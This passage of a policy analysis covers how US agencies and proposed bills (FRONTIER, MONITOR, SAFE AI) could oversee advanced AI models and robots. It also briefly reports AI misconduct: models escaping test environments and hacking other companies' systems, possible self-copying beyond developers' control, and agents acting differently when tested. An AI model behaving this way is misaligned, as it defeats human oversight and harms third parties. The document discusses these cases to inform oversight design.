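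Similar incentives exist in most of the eight cases. A robot maker can replace a Korean part with an American one, Tesla could add "(Supervised)" to a product name, and a Chinese developer could stop just short of two trillion parameters. None of these changes makes the product behave more safely. But designing for the test can also help. A satellite operator that chooses a lower orbit to meet the five-year rule leaves less debris for everyone else. A rule distorts design less when the property it measures is closely tied to the danger.

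Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that an agency with several goals will systematically neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. His main example is the US Forest Service, which critics accused of favouring timber production over environmental protection. The CPUC's 2023 decision followed a similar pattern. The commission gave more weight to collisions, which are easy to count, than to blocked fire engines, which it had no good way to measure. Acting on the blockages would also have slowed the expansion the companies wanted.

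Biber's theory concerns goals an agency already has. An agency with no safety mandate has even less reason to measure safety, because nobody will blame it for failing at a task it wasn't assigned.

One remedy is to bring in a second agency, which Biber says can act as a "lobbyist" or a "regulator". A lobbyist agency comments on decisions but cannot block them, while a regulator agency makes a binding judgement, which is more effective but causes more delay and litigation. The FCC works under both arrangements, since it can decline NASA's safety advice on satellites but must follow the security agencies' findings on robots.

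Freeman and Rossi list tools between these extremes, including a duty to respond publicly to another agency's comments. Such a duty would suit the FCC's relationship with NASA. It would add little burden, leave the decision with the FCC, and make it harder to ignore good technical advice without explanation.

Critics also say that these gates block safe products and let unsafe ones through. The Covered List can do both, and the order to Anthropic cut off harmless users along with potential attackers. Requiring several approvals blocks more safe products. If three agencies each approve a safe product 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, only 73 per cent of safe products get through all three.

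The complaint about unsafe products is weaker because most of them would have reached the market without the gate. The gate does extra harm only if people mistake its approval for a safety test, or if another agency relaxes its scrutiny because of it. A passenger could easily assume that a robotaxi with two state permits had passed two driving tests.

### Would more expertise help?

*The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 Brookings paper by University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo, makes the best-known case that existing agencies do not understand robots well enough. It begins with Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated by themselves. NHTSA could not rule out a software fault without help, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought it unrealistic to call on space engineers every time a machine malfunctioned.

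Calo gave examples of regulators being too strict and too lax. Nevada's first law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary cars with automatic braking, and the legislature had to replace the definition. Some critics thought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved surgical robots too quickly by treating them like conventional keyhole surgery. The FAA did not know what to tell Amazon about delivery drones, "and so it says 'no.'" Each agency learned slowly and seldom shared its lessons with the others.

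Calo proposed a small federal commission of engineers and lawyers. It would fund research and advise agencies, legislators and courts, but would not make rules, at least at first. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* doubted that such a body would remain advisory. Calo's text gives some support to that doubt, because it describes the commission as the "kernel" of an agency that could later regulate robots "in earnest".

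Later events partly support Calo, because the FCC and BIS both had to borrow expertise from other parts of the government. But this has worked better than Calo expected, at least for well-defined questions. The FAA also learned how to check that a delivery drone avoids other aircraft, although it took about a decade.

But more expertise would not have fixed every gate. The officials who listed foreign robots were applying rules about where a robot was built, so a roboticist's advice on how well the machines walked would have made no difference. Calo's commission would do more for an agency that asks about safety but cannot interpret the answer than for one whose legal task is something else.

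### Do lawmakers leave the work undone?

When a gate works, lawmakers may also assume that somebody is already dealing with the problem. The satellite case is some evidence of this. The FCC began asking about debris in 2004, and more than two decades later Congress still had not given any agency general authority over private activity in orbit. But Congress often leaves technical matters alone, and it might have been just as slow if the FCC had not acted.

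Other cases point the opposite way. California's legislature passed its law on the names of driver-assistance features while the DMV was pursuing Tesla. Americans for Responsible Innovation described the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", and reported that a Senate committee planned to consider legislation within weeks. It added that all three leading developers had recently published proposals for a federal law. Companies may become keener on a written rule once they have seen what the government can do without one.

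A gate that works quietly probably delays legislation more than one that causes a public fight. This makes policy design harder, because the quiet gates in these cases were generally better run.

### How far courts let agencies stretch

An American agency that wants to use an old power on a new product must consider whether a court will allow it. The U.S. Supreme Court set an important limit in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000).

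The FDA had said since its creation that it had no authority over tobacco, but in 1996 it reversed that position. The law's definition of a drug included articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and the FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It then banned sales to people under 18 and restricted advertising that might appeal to them.

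The Court ruled against the FDA even assuming that cigarettes could meet the definition. The law required the FDA to ensure that drugs and devices were safe and effective. Since the agency had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, the Court reasoned that the agency would have to ban cigarettes. Congress had passed several laws about tobacco without banning them. The Court also appealed to "common sense" about how Congress would delegate a decision of such economic and political importance.

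A product can therefore fit the words of a statute and still be outside the agency's power. A humanoid robot contains radio equipment, but that would not let the FCC set standards for how firmly the robot may grip a child's hand.

Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes that Congress explicitly gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. That was nine years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency lacked it, a long delay for such a dangerous product. When a court stops an agency from using a law written for other purposes, lawmakers may not quickly pass one that grants the authority.

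In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court developed this reasoning into what it called the major questions doctrine. The EPA had used the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables, and the Court held that Congress had not clearly given it that power. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for actions of extraordinary economic and political significance. Judges are especially suspicious when an agency claims to find an "unheralded power" in an old law.

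*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects smaller decisions too. Fishing companies brought the case because they objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. Since *Chevron* (1984), courts had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still leave some choices to an agency.

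The FCC's debris rules are more exposed to legal challenge as a result. A court would no longer defer to the FCC's view that its duty to license radio in the public interest extends to dead satellites. The FCC could reply that Congress chose a broad phrase to give it discretion. The five-year rule is probably too modest to count as a major question, but a detailed traffic-control system for every large constellation would carry more legal risk.

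The Covered List has a firmer legal basis because Congress told the FCC to act on security findings, so it may be among the hardest gates to overturn even though it has the least to do with a robot's behaviour. An accidental gatekeeper runs the greatest legal risk when it goes beyond its original subject to judge whether a product is safe. That risk discourages overreach, but it also discourages these regulators from considering safety, the most important question.

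These doctrines concern federal agencies. They do not limit California's regulators when they apply state law, let alone the Garante or China's ministries.

### Why security powers are harder to challenge

Companies have fewer ways to challenge a security decision. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets a company sue over an arbitrary or poorly explained decision. The company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But judges are reluctant to second-guess the government about foreign threats, and some of the evidence may be secret.

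The Constitution offers developers some protection. The Institute for Law & AI notes that in the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because the rules restrained speech in advance. Developers who want to publish model weights might make the same argument, though the institute thinks it may be weaker for weights, which instruct a computer but mean nothing to a human reader. The argument would be less useful to a company like Anthropic, which sells access to a model and keeps the weights private.

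In February 2026 the Supreme Court showed that emergency powers have limits. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court held by six votes to three that the power to regulate imports did not include the power to tax them. *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (King, Farah and Clark, 2026) pointed out that the doctrine conservatives had used against environmental rules now helped defeat a Republican president's tariffs.

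According to Reason (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that there was "no exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes" and that foreign affairs did not make it inapplicable. That would be a useful precedent for an AI company, but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the six-justice majority as sharply divided on the point. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

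The ruling also depended on the difference between taxing trade and blocking it. The 1977 law expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" imports and exports. A ban on foreign robots or model exports is much closer than a tariff to what security laws plainly allow. A company in Anthropic's position would therefore do better to argue that using a model is not an export than to argue that its model is harmless.

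Even a company with a winning argument might have to wait for a ruling. Trump announced the first of the tariffs in February 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled a year later. Lower courts had found the tariffs unlawful but left them in force during the appeals. The export controls on Anthropic's models, by comparison, lasted 18 days.

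## How these gates would handle more capable systems

The Commerce Department lifted its order on Anthropic before any judge could rule on it. A more capable system might leave officials even less time to act, and whether they could act would depend on how the company used the system. The four deployments below are hypothetical, but the legal powers are real, mostly American, and described as they stood in early December 2026.

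### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model that does AI research better than most of its staff, and decides not to sell it. Thousands of copies write code and run experiments on the company's own servers.

Most of the powers in the earlier cases depend on a sale, a passenger, an advertisement or a radio transmitter, and this model involves none of them. The most likely trigger is a foreign engineer who can copy the model weights, because BIS might treat that access as a deemed export. BIS no longer has a published control specifically for weights, so it would probably have to send another "is informed" letter. Officials would then ask who had access and what a foreign military could do with the weights. The company could comply by moving its foreign engineers to other work, without changing how the model runs.

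Laws written for AI do not reach much further. The preamble to the EU's AI Act excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and the use does not affect people's rights. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But it neither requires the state to test a model nor gives the state power to have one switched off.

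This gap already matters, because models have caused harm outside the companies that built them. Rep. Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, another member of Congress sought rules on containment (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Prosecutors can investigate a break-in afterwards, but computer crime law generally requires someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove if a model broke in without instructions.

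Another worry is that models will improve their successors faster than people can check the results. This is still largely a forecast, but many people in the industry share the concern. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. A bill responding to the statement would direct CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to track how AI systems research and develop later models, which would give officials at least some warning.

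### An agent for American customers only

In the second case, a company sells an agent that works on customers' computers for hours at a time, paying invoices and changing software. The company hosts the model itself. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, it checks every customer's nationality and sells only to American citizens and permanent residents.

BIS could still restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, but it would have no obvious basis for cutting off these customers. If one customer let a Canadian contractor use the agent, the argument over whether using a model is an export would start again.

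The FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers or engages in an "unfair" practice, which is one that causes substantial injury people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. An agent that empties customers' bank accounts could meet that test, so the FTC might well examine its behaviour. But the company does not need the FTC's approval to launch the agent, and the FTC would usually learn of the problem from people who had already lost money.

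### Weights that anyone can download

In the third case, an American company posts the weights of a powerful model on a public website. BIS's regulations generally do not cover published software and technology, so the agency would have to learn of the release and act before publication. The company could argue in court that an order not to publish violated its freedom of speech. If BIS stepped in, it would probably examine what a foreign military or a hacker could do with the model.

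Regulators have very little time to act once a model's weights are published. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which someone could download in about two and a quarter hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Commerce acted against Anthropic within a day of Amazon's warning, which was very fast for a government, but many people could download complete copies of published weights in that time.

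The European AI Office could order the developer to withdraw the model, but that would not remove the copies on other people's machines, just as the Garante's order against DeepSeek did not. The new Chinese proposal would at least require a licence before the first open release, though the ministry intends to grant it almost automatically.

### A humanoid built in Ohio

The last company builds a humanoid robot in Ohio with enough American parts to pass the domestic-content test. Because the robot contains radio equipment, it needs FCC authorization, and a laboratory measures its radio emissions. The company does not have to show the FCC that the robot can work safely around people, for example when carrying a pan of boiling water past a toddler.

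Here, other agencies do have safety duties. If families buy the robot, the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall when it finds a dangerous defect. If a warehouse buys it, the employer must keep the workplace safe, and federal or state inspectors can enforce that. But neither power involves approving the robot before it is sold, so an injury may be the first evidence anyone examines.

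A year later, the company replaces the robot's AI model with one that follows open-ended spoken instructions. The robot used to carry boxes, but now it will try to lift an elderly man out of the bath if asked. The new model does not affect the radio, so the company would not normally need to go back to the FCC. Although the danger is the same, the maker of a foreign robot that the FCC approved before July 2026 might have to go back after such a change.

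### What gets harder as systems improve

An update made Amazon's delivery drones more likely to misjudge their height, which is evidence that updates like the robot's can introduce new dangers. A more capable general-purpose model would probably make the problem worse, because one update can change how the model does thousands of different tasks.

Reviewing every version would soon cause a queue. If a company finished a new version every two weeks and each review took 30 days, two more versions would be waiting before the first review ended. Regulators could instead review only large changes, but someone would have to define "large". *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a commentary on a bill from July 2026, notes that officials would have to write criteria for a "substantial modification". Security patches would have to wait if the threshold were too low, and a company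 could change a model's behaviour completely in small steps if it were too high.

Long tasks also take longer to test. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent does something dangerous in fewer than one task in 10,000, officials would need to run about 30,000 tasks without a failure. If each task takes eight hours and they can run 1,000 copies at once, the test lasts ten days. This also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in use.

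Officials may not have ten days. In June 2026 the decision to stop Fable 5 took one day, while the testing and repairs took more than two weeks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This could work well for a model on the company's own servers, but some researchers expect that future models will be able to copy themselves to computers their developers do not control. If they are right, an order to the developer might come too late even for an unreleased model.

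Few people in government can run these tests. BIS depended on CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess Anthropic's safeguards, and hiring has been slow. By June, the US Tech Force, a federal programme recruiting cybersecurity specialists, had hired only ten people since its launch in December, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Those figures cover only one programme, but they suggest that a legal duty to test models will not produce enough testers by itself.

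Officials who lack a suitable power will probably use an unsuitable one. The June export order is the clearest evidence so far, but it is only one case. Four months later, a Pentagon official recommended using export controls to discipline AI companies, which makes a repeat more likely.

### The December 2025 order

The Trump administration's first attempt at a national approach to AI mainly targeted the states. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, as one of several actions meant to speed up the use of AI and reduce regulatory burdens. The order gave two existing agencies new tasks.

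The order told the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. That would have taken the FCC well beyond radio equipment. A disclosure standard could be useful, because developers would have to put their safety practices in writing. But an executive order cannot add to the powers Congress has given the FCC, and the Communications Act does not mention AI models. After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not expect a court to defer to its view that the Act covers them.

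The FTC had to issue a policy statement explaining how the ban on deceptive practices applies to AI and when that ban overrides state laws that require developers to alter a model's truthful output. The theory was that a company might deceive its customers by obeying such a law. The policy concerns the accuracy of what a model writes, and would do little about an agent that deletes files or a model that escapes from a test.

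The order does not seem to have led to a binding federal standard from either agency. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes partisan disagreement in Congress that month over whether new laws on children's online safety should override state law. Around the time of the next executive order, Rep. Lori Trahan was still complaining that "No federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

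### The June 2026 order

That next order, President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, dealt with dangerous capabilities directly. He gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

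An earlier draft of the executive order was much tougher, with a mandatory 90-day review and formal authority for the government to evaluate models, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* nevertheless described the final version as a shift towards federal oversight. Skadden advised companies to consider allowing for the 30 days when planning releases.

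Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to do well on it, and avoids giving attackers a list of what the government fears most. But it also means outside researchers cannot check whether the benchmark is any good. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would give the same score to two models that are equally good at breaking into computers, even if one does so only when told to and the other does so whenever it helps with a task.

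The order also has little effect on the four hypothetical deployments. A company that plans to publish its model's weights can decline to take part. The 30-day period comes before a planned release, so it wouldn't apply to a company that intends to keep its model internal. The order would apply to the humanoid only if its model were also good at hacking.

Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days after he signed it, Commerce made access for Anthropic's customers depend on a licence. The order and the licence requirement are easier to reconcile legally than politically, because another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including BIS's.

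The White House has since added more voluntary commitments. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted a charter. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. An auditor could examine a model that never leaves the company, which none of the older gates does well. It is not yet clear whether these auditors will get enough access, or what happens if a company ignores them. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups had already told Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory independent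 audits and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally".

### Three proposals for Commerce

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to make this oversight compulsory, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

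| Proposal | Who would test the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Government could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; the Commerce Secretary could block release |

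The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it harmful overall. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the draft's core as a separate bill on 23 July, which took only seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version. All three current proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

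The July version already dealt with part of the problem of internal models. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But a company can report only the risks it recognises, and a company that relies on a model to do its research has a reason not to look closely for them.

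Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, is the closest to ordinary premarket approval. It best suits models whose weights will be openly released, because officials would decide while the company still had the only copy. Because it applies at release, it would do less about a model the company never releases.

Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would partly solve the problem that a break-in nobody ordered is hard to prosecute.

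The bill's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. In the meantime, Commerce could stop a model without the standards and evaluators needed to judge it, as in June 2026. The sponsors promise due process, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the emergency power is for a "serious and immediate danger". That is better than a letter without reasons, but it would help to have the evaluators in place first.

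A new law could also take powers away. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Even a better bill could plausibly have this effect. If Congress sets out a specific procedure for stopping a model, a court may doubt that officials can still use a vague older power to do the same thing. Limiting officials to the new procedure would be welcome if it worked but dangerous otherwise, so a bill should state which older powers survive.

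None of the three proposals would help as much with the humanoid. An evaluator can test the model in a data centre and learn whether it follows instructions or helps with a cyberattack. But the robot's hands, sensors and balance also affect whether it drops the man it is lifting.

### Who should run the tests

The proposals also disagree about whether private organisations should test the models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests do not exist yet. The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition to improve verifiers' work. It argues that no developer would want a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent, and that Commerce could revoke the licence of one that did biased or shoddy work.

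But a developer that chooses its own verifier may care more about speed and price than about finding faults. The threat of losing a licence will deter verifiers from shoddy work only if Commerce can recognise it, so the government needs its own experts in either case. The foundation accepts this and wants a strong CAISI alongside the private verifiers.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a good case for public testing. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government service might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. If five companies each released a major model every two months, officials would have 30 models a year to review. At 30 days per model, three teams could do the work. Internal models and updates would add to it, perhaps a great deal, but governments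 already run much larger inspection services. The institute also warns that a rule of this kind binds only as far as CAISI has the capacity to apply it.

### A new agency, Commerce or the existing ones

A dedicated AI safety agency's jurisdiction would depend on what a model can do, rather than arising by accident. The agency could also keep a permanent team of specialists instead of borrowing them for each crisis. The strongest objection is that it would take years to hire staff and write rules, while models continue to advance. Congress could give it emergency powers and CAISI's existing staff on the first day, then add the full testing system later. This would answer much of the objection, provided that Congress also pays for the testers.

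Putting the regulator in Commerce would be quicker because BIS and CAISI are already there, but the department's main job is to help American business. A Commerce Secretary who has to promote American AI abroad may hesitate to declare an American model unsafe, or may go easier on companies that are useful to the president. The proposed office could also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the July bill created the responsible under secretary in a single line of definitions, as an appointee of the Commerce Secretary.

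Supporters of the Commerce design can reply that a new agency's head would probably answer to the president too, and that a law can protect the office wherever it is placed in government. Congress could give the office a separate safety duty, require it to publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. This reply is fair but depends on details that a one-line definition leaves out.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department's laboratories have long experience with secret and dangerous technology, but mostly with nuclear weapons rather than software that companies change every few weeks. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a framework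 with a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

The third design would keep the existing agencies in charge but make them consult CAISI. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, could ask CAISI about the humanoid's model and would have to explain publicly if it rejected the advice. This suits physical products, because the commission knows how household goods injure people and CAISI knows how models fail. Robot companies would also not have to deal with a second full regulator.

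An agency can consult CAISI only about something it already has the power to regulate. No agency would have to ask about the model that never leaves the company, and BIS would have no reason to ask about an agent with only American users. To fill these gaps, Congress would have to create most of a dedicated regulator. Defenders of the third design could answer that narrow new duties would be enough, such as a requirement to report on internal models, but someone would have to receive the reports, judge them and act on them within days.

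Consultation therefore works best as an addition to one of the other designs. A regulator in Commerce or a new agency could test the models, and the agencies that know about aircraft, cars and household goods could test the machines that use them.
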